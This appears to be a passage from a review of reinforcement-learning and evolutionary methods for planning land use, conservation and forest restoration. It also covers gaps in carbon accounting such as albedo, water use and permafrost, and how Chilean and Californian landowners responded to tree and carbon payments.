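Young and colleagues included carbon in their land-use objectives and covered the whole world. They used evolutionary search, although they note that standard reinforcement learning could address the same problem. The search starts with 100 small neural networks, scores each one on a sample of cells, and combines and alters the better ones over 100 generations. It scores each network's recommendations as a whole, without estimating how much each recommendation contributed.

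For each cell, a network proposes new shares of crops, pasture, rangeland, secondary forest (forest regrowing after earlier use) and other regrowing vegetation. The shares of cities and primary forest (forest that people have never cleared or logged) stay fixed, so primary forest is protected even if converting it would improve the carbon score.

The search has two objectives: to reduce carbon emissions and to change as little land as possible. Young and colleagues kept these objectives separate rather than combining them into one reward. They looked for a *Pareto front*, a set of policies where improving on one objective means doing worse on the other. They left the choice among these policies to the user.

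Two simple rules, which convert land to secondary forest up to a fixed limit in every cell, served as baselines. With about 20 percent of the land changed, the rules reduced emissions by 12 and 14 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and an evolved policy reduced them by 18. Yet the evolved policy beat the better rule on both objectives in only one of 24,204 test cells. Its advantage came from a few very large changes made where they saved the most carbon.

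The rules could not do this because they were limited to changing 35 percent of any cell. A fairer test would rank cells by the carbon saved per hectare converted and convert the highest-ranked cells first. If that ranking did as well as the evolved policy, most of the gain would come from removing the limit on each cell.

The predicted savings also depend on how closely the surrogate matches BLUE. Young and colleagues tested it on historical land-use changes, where its average error was only 0.05 tonnes per hectare, but most of those changes were far smaller than the ones the policies propose. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, was slightly more accurate on the global test, but they rejected it because it predicted almost no carbon effect from large conversions. The neural network they chose agreed with BLUE on which conversions save carbon and roughly how they rank, but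 this does not show that a predicted saving of 18 tonnes is accurate. The network also wrongly predicted large emissions from converting deserts in Australia and northern Africa to crops.

### What happened to food production

The policies mostly turned cropland into secondary forest. They made larger changes in places such as the American Midwest, South and Southeast Asia, continental Europe and the Pampas of South America, and changed dry rangeland very little. Many of the regions they changed most are good places to grow food, but neither objective included food production.

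Young and colleagues then added a third objective, to change as little cropland as possible. Forbidding any loss of cropland gave poor results on the other two objectives, but the search found policies that beat the stronger of the two original rules on all three. One of these policies converted slightly less cropland than the rule and made up the difference by removing more pasture. Pasture also produces food, so the added objective shifted some of the loss to food production that it did not measure.

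Other outcomes are still missing. Young and colleagues name nitrate pollution, water use and food production as possible objectives for later work. None of the objectives counts species. Secondary forest is a single class, so a secondary forest cell gets the same carbon score whichever trees grow there.

### Simulating species as well as land

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version of CAPTAIN, a program for choosing conservation areas. This version simulates how populations of different species reproduce, spread and die across a grid while the climate changes and human disturbance increases. At each step, the agent can spend part of a budget on protecting an area, which keeps disturbance there low. The main reward is the number of species that survive.

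CAPTAIN learns by *evolution strategies*. It makes random changes to the agent's neural network, runs a full simulation with each altered copy, and moves the network towards the changes that raised the final reward.

Over 250 simulations, the agent saved on average 26 percent more species than random selection when it received a full survey at every step. The improvement was 24.9 percent with error-prone records of which species were present, like those volunteers might collect. It was 20 percent with a full survey only at the start, so having up-to-date information mattered more than having exact counts.

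Silvestro and colleagues also trained agents on other rewards. An agent rewarded for total protected area protected 27.6 percent more cells than random selection by choosing the cheapest ones, but it lost an average of 13.6 percent more species. That increase in losses was not statistically significant because results varied widely between simulations, but the agent clearly lost more species than the one rewarded for saving them. An agent rewarded for the commercial value of surviving species, such as the price of their timber, reduced species losses by 10.9 percent, less than half the improvement of the species agent.

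The area result clearly shows that a reward based on area is incomplete, even though area seems closely related to species survival and international conservation targets often count it. The agent met its area goal by buying cheap land, largely regardless of what lived there.

Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used conservation planning program. CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64 percent of simulations when both programs chose all their areas at once, and in 77 percent when they chose one area at a time. On data for 1,517 tree species in Madagascar, with a budget for at most 10 percent of the land, CAPTAIN protected at least a tenth of every species' range in 68 percent of runs, compared with at most 2 percent for Marxan. Marxan is normally used to find the cheapest way to meet a target, so the researchers had to adapt it to a fixed budget, a task closer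 to the one CAPTAIN was built for.

### Restoring land for carbon or for species

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, extended CAPTAIN from protecting areas to restoring them and added carbon to the reward. In this version, the number of plants of one species in one cell changes at each step according to

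N_new = min( N · (1 − S·δ) · G + I, K )

N is the current number of plants, δ is the level of disturbance, S is the species' sensitivity to disturbance, and G is the species' growth rate. I is the number of plants that arrive as seeds from other cells, and K is the most plants the cell can hold.

Suppose a cell holds 40 plants of a species, with S = 0.8, δ = 0.5 and G = 1.5, and that no seeds arrive. The cell will next hold 40 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 36 plants, so the species is declining. Restoration sets δ to zero, and the number rises to 60 if the cell has room.

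The model calculates carbon by multiplying the number of plants of each species by a fixed amount per plant. It does not track age, so it counts a seedling as storing as much carbon as a full-grown tree. Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge that carbon may build up faster in the model than in reality.

The agent describes each cell with 16 numbers, including its disturbance, cost, possible carbon gain and threatened species. Some of the numbers count the cell's species that do not yet occur in any restored cell, which helps the agent avoid choosing several sites with the same species. A small neural network turns these numbers into a score, and at each step the agent restores the 100 cells with the highest scores. After 30 steps, it has restored 3,000 cells, about 30 percent of the simulated land.

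The total reward is

R = w_carbon · R_carbon + w_species · R_species + 0.5 · R_budget

The first two weights always add up to 0.5. R_species is based on the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells, and it gives a critically endangered species 64 times the weight of one that is not at risk. If plants outside the restored cells died, the share inside would rise, which would raise the score even though the species was worse off. This flaw probably mattered little in these simulations, because disturbance outside the restored cells stayed constant, but it could mislead an agent in a region where disturbance was getting worse.

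Silvestro and colleagues trained five policies with different weights and tested each on 100 simulations with 500 species. The carbon-only policy increased stored carbon by 24 percent, and the species-only policy by just over 11 percent. Extinction risk fell for 30 percent of species under the carbon-only policy and for 71 to 76 percent under the other four.

Even a small weight on species produced most of that improvement. With weights of 0.4 on carbon and 0.1 on species, the policy reduced extinction risk for about as many species as the species-only policy did, and gave up only a little carbon. The carbon-only agent must therefore have passed over many sites that were nearly as good for carbon and much better for species, because its reward did not include species.

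The way the model reassesses extinction risk may exaggerate the jump. A species can move to a lower risk category once it occupies restored cells that make up 10 percent of its natural range. Choosing slightly different sites could take many species past that threshold at once. The measure also overlaps with the reward, since both count how much of a species is inside restored cells.

Payments for carbon can create the same incentive as the carbon-only reward. Silvestro and colleagues set a carbon price at which the carbon-only policy broke even. At that price, the policy with a small weight on species made a loss equal to about 10 percent of its restoration costs, and the species-only policy made a loss of about 50 percent. Adding a payment for each species that was no longer threatened could make all five policies profitable. The simulation uses arbitrary units for carbon and money, so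 it does not show how large such a payment should be.

### The Atlantic Forest

Silvestro and colleagues then trained three of the policies further on data from the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America and applied them there. The data covered about 3,800 tree and shrub species. Each policy chose 4,800 cells measuring 10 kilometres across, which make up about 30 percent of the forest region. The ranges below come from 30 runs.

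| Predicted result | Carbon only | Equal weights on carbon and species | Species only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | 69.3–70.0 | 54.3–58.8 | 30.1–36.9 |
| Species found in no restored cell | 42–55 | 3–16 | 2–8 |
| Endangered and critically endangered species still in those categories, out of about 420 | 15–38 | 0–4 | 0–1 |

Giving species and carbon equal weight reduced carbon by roughly a fifth but brought most of the species missed by the carbon-only policy into restored areas. Putting all the weight on species reduced carbon much further and added only a few more species. The equal-weight policy was also slightly cheaper than the carbon-only one. It included only 63 percent of the cells that the carbon-only policy chose.

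Several of the inputs are rough. Silvestro and colleagues estimated each species' carbon from its wood density and maximum height. They drew growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance at random from assumed distributions, and also filled in missing extinction risks at random. From run to run, 94 percent of the carbon-only map stayed the same, compared with only 74 percent of the species-only map. When they added random errors to the carbon and cost data, agreement dropped to as little as 51 percent. The evidence that counting species helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing any particular cell.

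The carbon-only policy did not harm wildlife in either set of results. In the simulations, it reduced the number of threatened species by about 25 percent. However, it missed much larger gains that were possible from restoring the same area. As in the Finnish spruce models, the available actions largely explain the lack of harm. The agent could only remove disturbance and let native plants recover, so it could not replace habitat with a fast-growing plantation.

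The same places can also suit both carbon and species goals, especially when the aim is to keep carbon that is already stored. *Maximizing Nature-based Solutions using Artificial Intelligence* (Alejo, Luers and colleagues, 2026) used a reinforcement learning agent to look for the best land to conserve and restore across Canada. Its strongest conservation scenario combined threatened species with *irrecoverable carbon*, which is carbon that could not be regained by 2050 if it were lost. According to *AI-driven study maps Canada’s best opportunities for conservation and restoration* (Sustainability in the Digital Age, 2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, this scenario did better than Canada's existing protected areas on threatened species, ecological integrity and surface water stability.

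That scenario rewarded species directly, so it does not show that carbon alone would have protected them. The framework also leaves out climate change projections and does not fully account for the cost of converting land. Both limitations could change which places look best, particularly in the north.

### Smaller steps and a different learning method

CAPTAIN used evolution strategies, which score each simulation only by its final result, so its training could not identify which of the agent's choices had helped. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) replaced them in *Beyond Expected Value* with PPO, the method used to train two of the BoreaRL agents. They tested it on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand, with a budget of 17,000 protected cells.

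PPO requires the probability of the agent's choice, which CAPTAIN's usual rule of taking the highest-scoring cells does not provide. During training, Quintero Ossa and colleagues instead had the agent draw cells one at a time from those remaining, with higher-scoring cells more likely to be drawn. The probability of the whole selection is the product of the probabilities of these draws. For 1,000 cells that product is too small for stable training, so the agent chose 50 cells per step over 340 steps.

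They also replaced the ordinary critic, which predicts the average future reward, with a *distributional critic*, which predicts the full range of possible totals, including the worst ones.

| Method | Cells per step | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | – |
| Evolution strategies | 1,000 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | Not reported |
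| Evolution strategies | 50 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 58 hours |
| PPO | 50 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 19 hours |
| PPO, distributional critic | 50 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 43 hours |
| PPO, distributional critic, worst quarter only | 50 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 55 hours |

Most of the improvement came from choosing fewer cells per step and reassessing the map more often, rather than from switching to PPO. When Quintero Ossa and colleagues retrained the older method with 50 cells per step, it matched PPO in leaving no species in the endangered category. PPO took about a third of the training time, but it left more species near threatened, vulnerable and critically endangered than the older method did with the same step size.

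PPO also used a new reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. At each step, the program compared the ecological value of the selected cells with the average of those still available, so random choices scored about zero. This gives the agent useful feedback on each choice, but the reward no longer directly measures the change in extinction risk.

### Planning for bad futures

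A policy with the best average result can still do badly when conditions are poor. Suppose one policy always loses 5 species, while another loses 2 species in three out of four equally likely futures and 12 in the fourth. The second policy loses fewer species on average (4.5), but it loses 7 more than the first in the worst future.

*Conditional value at risk* measures this kind of exposure by averaging only the worst outcomes. Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried to improve this average by training an agent only on the worst quarter of its simulated episodes. Each episode had a different pattern of random disturbance, meant to represent events such as marine heatwaves.

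The test could not show whether the method works. Each trained policy produced the same species counts under all ten disturbance patterns, so the results in the worst quarter of cases matched the average. The disturbances were too mild to move any species into another risk category, and every episode used the same climate projection.

Quintero Ossa and colleagues report that training on the worst quarter of episodes improved none of their measures, but their table shows mixed results. The agent trained this way left fewer species near-threatened and fewer vulnerable than the agent with the same critic trained on all episodes, but it left two endangered, compared with none. Each result comes from one training run, and the worst-quarter agent saw twice as many episodes per update, so these small differences are weak evidence for or against the method.

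A useful test would include several climate projections and disturbances severe enough to cause real losses. Even then, a risk-sensitive agent would guard only against bad outcomes that are included in its reward.

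## What carbon accounting omits or miscounts

A carbon reward can mislead an agent in two ways. The carbon figure may be wrong, for instance because it leaves out rotting stumps. Better accounting can correct this error. The reward may also miss the forest's effects on things other than carbon, such as the flow of a nearby stream, which even an accurate carbon figure doesn't measure.

### Carbon left over from the last forest

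Roots, stumps and branches left after a clear-cut release carbon dioxide as they rot. The timber also releases its carbon as people burn or throw away the products made from it. An account that starts from zero on planting day and counts only the new trees misses these releases.

Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of initial pools on carbon balance calculations*, a preprint on larch plantations in north-eastern China, estimated the size of this error. Their simulation has three carbon pools: living trees, dead material (dead trees, felling residues and litter) and wood products. Dead material and products decay exponentially, as wood products do in Assmuth's model. Sawn wood has a half-life of 35 years, particle board 20, paper 3 and biofuel 2. They assume that 40 percent of a sawlog becomes sawn wood, 30 percent particle board, 10 percent paper and 20 percent biofuel. About 56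 percent of the sawlog's carbon is still in products after 10 years, and 20 percent after 50. Half of pulpwood becomes paper and half fuel, so only about 7 percent of its carbon is still in products after 10 years.

Foresters seldom know how earlier owners managed a site, so Jiang and colleagues had to estimate the leftover pools from the stand as it is now. They simulated many management plans and fitted equations that predict the pools from the stand's age, site quality and basal area, the combined cross-section of its trunks. They then started new simulations from the predicted pools and repeated the cycle until the results settled. The table shows how the starting pools changed the calculated uptake when the owner managed for timber alone.

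| Tonnes of CO₂ taken up per hectare | Starting pools left out | Starting pools included |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer site, each year before the first thinning | 17 | 7 |
| Better site, each year before the first thinning | 18 | 10 |
| Poorer site, total up to the first thinning | about 100 | 40 |
| Better site, total up to the first thinning | 232 | 130 |
| Better site, total from age 17 to 41 | 204 | 75 |

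Leaving out the starting carbon pools made the better site's carbon benefit look almost three times as large as it was. On the poorer site, the full carbon balance from age 27 to 49 was zero. A newly planted stand was a net source of carbon dioxide for the first 5 to about 10 years, according to the preprint.

This error would not make an agent fell trees at the wrong age, because old stumps lower every plan's score equally as long as management does not change how fast they rot. It could still mislead an agent that chooses where to plant, because a freshly felled site has far more rotting wood than an old pasture.

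### Baselines, permanence and felling elsewhere

A *baseline* is an estimate of how much carbon would have been stored without the change in management. Only carbon stored above the baseline is a gain, and one way offset schemes issue too many credits is by setting the baseline too low.

In the larch model, raising the carbon price from zero to 600 yuan a tonne lengthened the best rotation from 49 to 88 years on the poorer site and from 41 to 86 on the better one. Compared with timber management, carbon prices of 200 to 600 yuan added 1 to 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide uptake per hectare a year. This gain lasts only while forests switch to the longer rotations, which takes 57 to 88 years. After that, the average carbon stock at the highest price stays about 70 percent higher but stops growing. A government could pay only for uptake above the baseline, and owners would manage their forests the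 same way at a much lower public cost.

*Permanence* is how long the carbon stays out of the air. In a single larch stand, clear-felling released most of the extra carbon, and the total gain over a rotation was close to zero. Even so, carbon payments made up 81 to 87 percent of the plantation's discounted value at the highest price, because the owner received them early and paid for the releases decades later. Jiang and colleagues therefore question the use of discounted carbon payments, except where early uptake allows time for other ways of removing carbon dioxide.

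Fire can release the carbon sooner. UNU-INWEH, a United Nations University institute, warns in *From Carbon Accounting to Net Cooling* (2026) that dense conifer plantations build up continuous fuel and add to water stress, which leaves their carbon vulnerable in drought years. If the risk of fire were 1 percent a year, a stand would have about a 40 percent chance of burning within 50 years.

*Displacement*, also called leakage, happens when one owner fells less and other owners fell more to supply the same buyers. On the poorer larch site, the highest carbon price cut wood production from 12.5 to 7.5 cubic metres per hectare a year. If other forests supplied all of the missing 5 cubic metres, they would lose about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year before any regrowth, at roughly a tonne per cubic metre. The larch site gains at most 2.2 tonnes a year during the switch. In practice other forests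 might replace only part of the wood, but an account covering only the larch site would record none of their loss.

Producing less wood can also raise emissions if builders use more steel and cement instead. This effect is likely to shrink as energy becomes cleaner. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that each tonne of carbon in Finnish sawn softwood avoided 0.96 tonnes of fossil carbon in 2020 but will avoid only 0.35 in 2050.

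### Dark trees on snow

An accurate carbon account can still misjudge the climate effect of a northern forest if it leaves out albedo. To estimate the size of this effect, Betts (2000), in *Offset of the potential carbon sink from boreal forestation*, used a climate model to simulate the same 20 years of weather twice, once with crops and once with dense conifers on northern land that could support forest. The model's albedo in deep snow was at most 0.78 for cropland and 0.26 for conifers. Over a year, the conifers lowered the albedo of boreal land by 0.1 to 0.3.

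The real difference may be larger. In *Albedo over the boreal forest* (1997), Betts and Ball (a different Betts) measured average winter albedos of 0.11 at mostly spruce sites and 0.15 at jack pine sites. In the 2000 paper, Betts estimated that such low values would increase the warming effect in the snowiest regions by the equivalent of about 25 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

### Converting albedo to tonnes of carbon

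Albedo and carbon dioxide both change how much heat the Earth keeps, so researchers can express one in terms of the other. They look for the carbon emission that would have the same warming effect as the darker land. Betts starts from a standard formula for carbon dioxide:

F = 5.35 · ln(1 + ΔC / C₀)

F is the change in the planet's average heating, in watts per square metre. C₀ is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, 363.8 parts per million in 1997, and ΔC is the rise that would cause the same heating. Solving for ΔC and converting it to a mass gives the equivalent emission:

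E = 2 · M · (e^(F/5.35) − 1)

M is the mass of carbon in the atmosphere, about 775 billion tonnes at that concentration. The factor of 2 is there because oceans and land absorb about half of what people emit, so it takes 2 tonnes of emissions to leave 1 tonne in the air. (The published version of this step divides by C₀ once too often. Without the extra division, the formula reproduces Betts's results.)

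Conifers on one hectare might absorb an extra 16 watts per square metre, averaged over the year. This falls within the range Betts simulated, from 3 in temperate regions to more than 20 in eastern Canada and eastern Siberia.

1. The Earth's surface covers about 51 billion hectares, so the hectare adds F = 16 / 51 billion = 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per square metre to the global average.
2. Dividing by 5.35 gives 5.86 × 10⁻¹¹. For numbers this small, e^x − 1 is practically equal to x.
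3. Multiplying by 775 billion tonnes gives 45 tonnes of carbon in the air.
4. Doubling this gives an equivalent emission of about 91 tonnes of carbon.

Betts's average for Canada outside British Columbia is 90 tonnes per hectare. A conifer plantation there would store about 60 tonnes per hectare over a rotation, so planting it on farmland would warm the climate as much as emitting 30 tonnes per hectare. A carbon reward would count the same plantation as a gain of 60 tonnes.

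| Region | Carbon stored (tonnes per hectare) | Albedo warming, as tonnes of carbon | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada outside British Columbia | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| British Columbia | 190 | 80 | 110 |
| Nordic countries | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| China | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Western Europe | 140–280 | 30 | 110–250 |

British Columbia differs from the rest of Canada mostly because its trees store three times as much carbon. Its milder climate also brings less snow.

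### Newer albedo maps

Hasler, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for albedo change to identify climate-positive tree cover restoration*, repeated the calculation with satellite data. They mapped 24 possible changes from open land to forest, on a grid with cells about 5 kilometres across at the equator. For each month, they multiplied the change in albedo by the extra heat absorbed per unit of albedo change under that month's sun and sky. They used the same carbon dioxide formula, but replaced Betts's factor of 2 with a curve for how carbon dioxide leaves the air over 100 years.

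At the median location, the change in albedo from restoring trees would cancel 52 percent of the stored carbon's benefit. In the boreal zone, restoration would cause net warming on 34 percent of the land and lose more than half its benefit on 72 percent. Dry regions would do worse, with net warming on 72 percent of temperate grassland and savanna. Carbon Brief's *Mapping where tree planting has the greatest climate benefit* lists central Asia and the Sahel among the affected areas. In moist tropical forest, restoration would cause net warming on only 3 percent of the land.

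These differences matter for an agent that chooses sites across a map. Hasler and colleagues found that albedo reduced the total climate benefit by 20, 53 and 81 percent on three published maps of places suitable for new trees. On the worst-affected map, restoring only the 35 percent of land with the smaller albedo losses would bring about 2.5 times the climate benefit of restoring all of it. An agent rewarded for carbon alone would have no reason to leave the other 65 percent unplanted. Real projects tend to be in better places. Of the project areas that Hasler and colleagues checked, 84 percent had a net climate benefit, although two-thirds lost at least a fifth of their benefit to albedo.

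UNU-INWEH reports that in the Taiga Plains of north-western Canada, the heat that dark spruce forests absorb offsets 6 to 20 percent of their reported carbon gain. Betts's figures for most of Canada imply an offset of 150 percent. Betts assumed that dense conifers replaced open farmland, and counted carbon over one rotation. Starting from land with some trees, or allowing more time for growth, would give a lower percentage, so an offset figure is hard to interpret without the starting land cover and the growth period. UNU-INWEH also reports that Canada's accounting rules largely leave out this heat.

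Betts and Hasler compare open land with mature forest. A young forest can darken the land well before its trunks hold much carbon, so a plantation that eventually cools the climate may warm it first. As the climate warms, northern land will have less snow for trees to cover, which should reduce the warming effect of lower albedo there.

The conversion also leaves out clouds and evaporation. Bonan (2008) concludes that evaporation makes tropical forests cool the climate more than their carbon storage alone would, but that its effect in temperate forests is unclear. In *Biogeophysical effects of land use on climate*, Betts, Falloon and colleagues likewise expect a double benefit in the tropics, from carbon and from more evaporation and cloud.

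### Water and soil

Trees usually use more water than grass or crops because they draw more from the soil and their crowns catch rain that evaporates before it reaches the ground. Fast-growing evergreens such as pines and eucalypts, which planters often choose for carbon, use especially large amounts.

Jackson, Jobbágy and colleagues (2005), in *Trading Water for Carbon with Biological Carbon Sequestration*, collected 504 yearly observations from river catchments where people had planted trees on grassland, shrubland or cropland. Streamflow fell by an average of 38 percent, or 180 millimetres a year. The paper's better-known figure of 52 percent applies to plantations 10 to 20 years old. In 13 percent of cases, the stream dried up completely for at least a year. This was more likely under eucalypts than pines, and in places with less than 1,000 millimetres of rain a year.

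The extra moisture in the air could in principle return as rain. Jackson and colleagues tested this by simulating 72 million hectares of new plantations in the United States, the area an economic model predicted would be planted at a payment of 100 dollars per tonne of carbon. Simulated summer rainfall in the most heavily planted areas fell by as much as 30 millimetres a month. Only northern Florida and southern Georgia showed signs of extra local rain.

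The soil under plantations was also more acidic than under neighbouring grass or shrubs in 98 of 114 comparisons. The median fall was 0.3 pH units, which about doubles the concentration of acid. On the Argentine Pampas, the groundwater under one eucalypt plantation was about 15 times as electrically conductive as the surrounding groundwater, a sign of much more salt. The amount of salt depended on soil texture and very little on tree species. Salt built up most in medium-textured soils, because rain washes it out of sand and clay lets too little groundwater through.

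In some places, trees' higher water use is an advantage. South-western Australia has 4.4 million hectares of salt-damaged land because farmers cleared the native woodland and the salty groundwater rose. New trees there lower the water table and store carbon. Trees can also dry out waterlogged fields, and they may restore water quality on cropland that was once forest.

### Frozen ground

Carbon accounting miscounts the carbon in permafrost if it leaves out old frozen carbon, and it doesn't measure the ground collapse that thaw can cause. The world's permafrost holds an estimated 1.3 to 1.7 trillion tonnes of carbon, according to the review *Assessing the climate benefits of afforestation* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). Canada's managed boreal forests hold about 28 billion tonnes.

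The review describes a 26-year experiment near Fairbanks, Alaska, in which US Army researchers left one plot forested, removed the trees from a second but let moss, grass and small shrubs grow, and kept a third clear of all vegetation, including moss. The forest preserved the permafrost, and clearing made the thaw significantly worse. One reason is that trees draw water from the soil, and drier soil conducts less heat downwards.

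This is good evidence for keeping an existing forest on permafrost, but weaker evidence for planting a new one. Seedlings give little shade for years, and machines that prepare the site could damage the insulating moss. Snow also collects most deeply in openings on the sheltered side of trees, so a thin plantation might keep the ground warmer in winter than open land or dense forest would.

Dsouza and colleagues leave open whether planting in the Canadian north would cool the climate. They argue that an assessment has to combine carbon with albedo, evaporation, snow and permafrost, follow them over time, and use the future climate rather than today's. It also has to specify the species, density and slope, since these can change the result. Few carbon estimates do all this. The University of Waterloo's *Strategic tree planting brings meaningful carbon reductions*, a statement about a later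 study of planting at Canada's northern forest edge, leaves permafrost and snow cover to further work.

### Species

A tonne of carbon counts the same in an old native forest as in a single-species plantation. Storing more carbon helps wildlife if the trees are also good habitat, but harms wildlife if they replace better habitat. Neither the Finnish spruce model nor CAPTAIN let the agent replace habitat with a plantation, so they could show mainly the benefit to wildlife.

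Planting trees on native grassland is the clearest case of possible harm. Hasler and colleagues advise against it because it can reduce biodiversity and many of the trees die. One of the three maps they tested excluded grassy regions to protect wildlife, which also left out land with large albedo losses. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues report that restoring forest on floodplains can help maintain biodiversity and reduce erosion and flooding.

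There is also no formula for converting species or streamflow into carbon, as there is for albedo. A tonne of carbon has the same effect on the climate wherever it is, so its effect can be compared with that of absorbed sunlight. A dry stream harms the people and animals along it, and storing more carbon elsewhere does not bring the water back. Any exchange rate between carbon and species or streamflow would be a value judgement.

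### How the effects vary with place

| Effect | What usually happens as trees store more carbon | Where this reverses or becomes a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected sunlight | Falls, most strongly on snowy or pale, dry land | Some tropical sites, where new forest reflects slightly more |
| Streamflow | Falls when trees replace grass, shrubs or crops | Waterlogged land or land with rising salty groundwater, where using more water helps |
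| Soil condition | Becomes more acid, and saltier in some places | Limestone soils resist acidity; trees can reverse salt damage in south-western Australia |
| Permafrost protection | Rises where owners keep existing forest; uncertain for new planting | Possibly thin or broadleaved stands that let deep snow build up |
| Biodiversity | Rises where native forest recovers or old trees stay standing | Plantations on native grassland or in place of old forest |

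## What landowners did when paid for trees or carbon

For decades, governments have paid landowners to plant trees or store carbon. Owners respond to what the payment is based on, much as an agent responds to its reward, but their decisions affect real forests. Unlike the Finnish and CAPTAIN agents, owners can also replace native forest with a plantation.

### Chile's plantation subsidy

From 1974 to 2012, Chile's Decree Law 701 covered 75 percent of the cost of planting trees and helped pay for managing the plantations. The government was worried about eroded farmland and wanted to build up the timber industry. The law restricted payments for planting on native forest land, but officials enforced this loosely. Some owners got around the restriction by clearing native forest, using the land temporarily for something else, and then planting.

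Nobody can observe what Chile would have looked like without the subsidy, so its effect has to come from a model. One such model uses satellite maps of central and southern Chile from 1986, 2001 and 2011, sampled at about 112,000 points a kilometre apart. It assumes that each owner chooses between plantation, native forest, shrubland and farming according to

U = V + ε

where V is the part of a land use's value that the data can explain, such as its expected profit, and ε covers everything the data do not record. Past conversions show how strongly owners responded to differences in profit. The model then removes the subsidy from the profit on plantations and simulates the whole period again, 1,000 times. A third set of simulations keeps the subsidy but never pays it on native forest.

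| Effect of the subsidy, 1986 to 2011 | As Chile paid it | If never paid on native forest |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations (hectares) | +41,500 | +29,300 |
| Native forest (hectares) | −12,200 | −1,700 |
| Carbon in plants above ground (tonnes) | −46,000 | +573,000 |

Chile's subsidy increased tree cover but did not increase carbon. In the southern region of Los Ríos, native rainforest holds 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while a plantation averages 37 over its rotation. Replacing one hectare of that rainforest with plantation cancels the gain from planting about three hectares of bare land. But in the drier central regions, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than native forest.

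The subsidy was worse for species than for carbon. It slightly reduced the average number of species across the landscape, because a site in native forest has 14 to 41 percent more plant species than a comparable plantation. Excluding native forest from the subsidy would have avoided 78 percent of that loss. The rest came mostly from planting on shrubland and poor farmland, some of which would otherwise have grown back into native forest.

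These effects are small compared with what happened in Chile over the same years. Plantations grew by 1.27 million hectares in the simulations with the subsidy, and about 97 percent of that growth also occurred without it, because plantation forestry was already profitable. The government paid 408 million dollars towards 912,000 hectares of planting, which is almost 10,000 dollars for each of the 41,500 hectares that the subsidy added.

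The estimated carbon loss is 46,000 tonnes, plus or minus 87,000, so it may be zero. That margin reflects only how precisely 1,000 simulations estimate their own average, so it understates the uncertainty about the real effect. The model also leaves out carbon in soil, roots and wood products, as well as any clearing before 1986.

Chile paid landowners based on the trees they planted. The main fault was that the payment did not account for native forest, so owners received the same amount even if native forest disappeared. Weak enforcement added a loophole.

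### California's regional averages

California has a programme that pays for carbon itself. The state caps emissions from most of its economy, and companies can cover a small part of theirs with offset credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has kept out of the air. The limit is 4 percent of a company's emissions from 2021 to 2025 and 6 percent from 2026 to 2030, according to *California’s Compliance Offset Program* (2021) from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the programme.

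Most credits go to owners whose forests already hold more carbon than the regional average. The owner models how the forest might have been logged over 100 years without the payment, and receives credits at the start for the difference. Before deductions, the calculation is

credits = area × (C − B), where B cannot be lower than P

C is the carbon per acre now, B is the average carbon per acre over the 100 modelled years, and P is the average for similar forest types in the region. The limit stops owners from claiming they would have cleared the whole forest.

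Owners earn more when B is lower, so P determines most payments. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* that 89 percent of the projects they analysed had a B within 5 percent of P. According to one project's documents, its developers used linear optimisation, a standard mathematical search method, to get B as close to the limit as possible.

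P was flawed because it averaged across very different forests. The Southern Cascades region, in northern California and Oregon, combines wet forest near the coast with drier forest inland. Mixed conifers in the wet part hold an average of 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but P for the whole region is 121.8. An owner with 10,000 acres of ordinary wet forest could therefore claim 287,000 credits before deductions, worth about 3.9 million dollars at the price Badgley and colleagues used, even if the land held no more carbon than neighbouring forest. Projects in the region cluster in the wet part.

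To measure the error, Badgley and colleagues replaced P with an average for forests of the same type. An algorithm matched the tree species in each project to a forest type, and the team averaged the US Forest Service's survey plots of that type in the same region. They recalculated the credits for 65 projects and estimated that 30 million of the 102 million credits should not have been issued, with a 90 percent range of 20.5 to 38.6 million.

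In the oddest case, the rules let a New Mexico project of mostly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which P was zero. The project received 4.4 million credits at the start, but it held less carbon than the average forest of its own type and should have received none. A few Californian projects dominated by tanoak received too few credits.

### The replies from the regulator and its supporters

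CARB called the result a comparison with another method, not an evaluation of its programme. It objected that the new averages came from fewer survey plots, with unknown uncertainty, and ignored the legal and financial limits on logging that owners must include in B. Best (2021) made a similar case in *“Massive Over-Crediting” of California’s forest offsets?*, written for the Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group. She had served on the working group behind the forest rules, and warned that small samples could have errors as large as 100 percent and would make it easier to pick convenient plots. She proposed keeping the system and adding data where plots are scarce.

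The point about sample size is fair for single projects, especially in Alaska, where some ranges are very wide, but it does not overturn the overall result. Badgley and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from the variation between plots, and even the low end of their range is 20.5 million credits. Their algorithm also chose plots by a fixed rule, which leaves little room for hand-picking them. The legal and financial limits can only have raised B, yet most projects reported a B close to the minimum.

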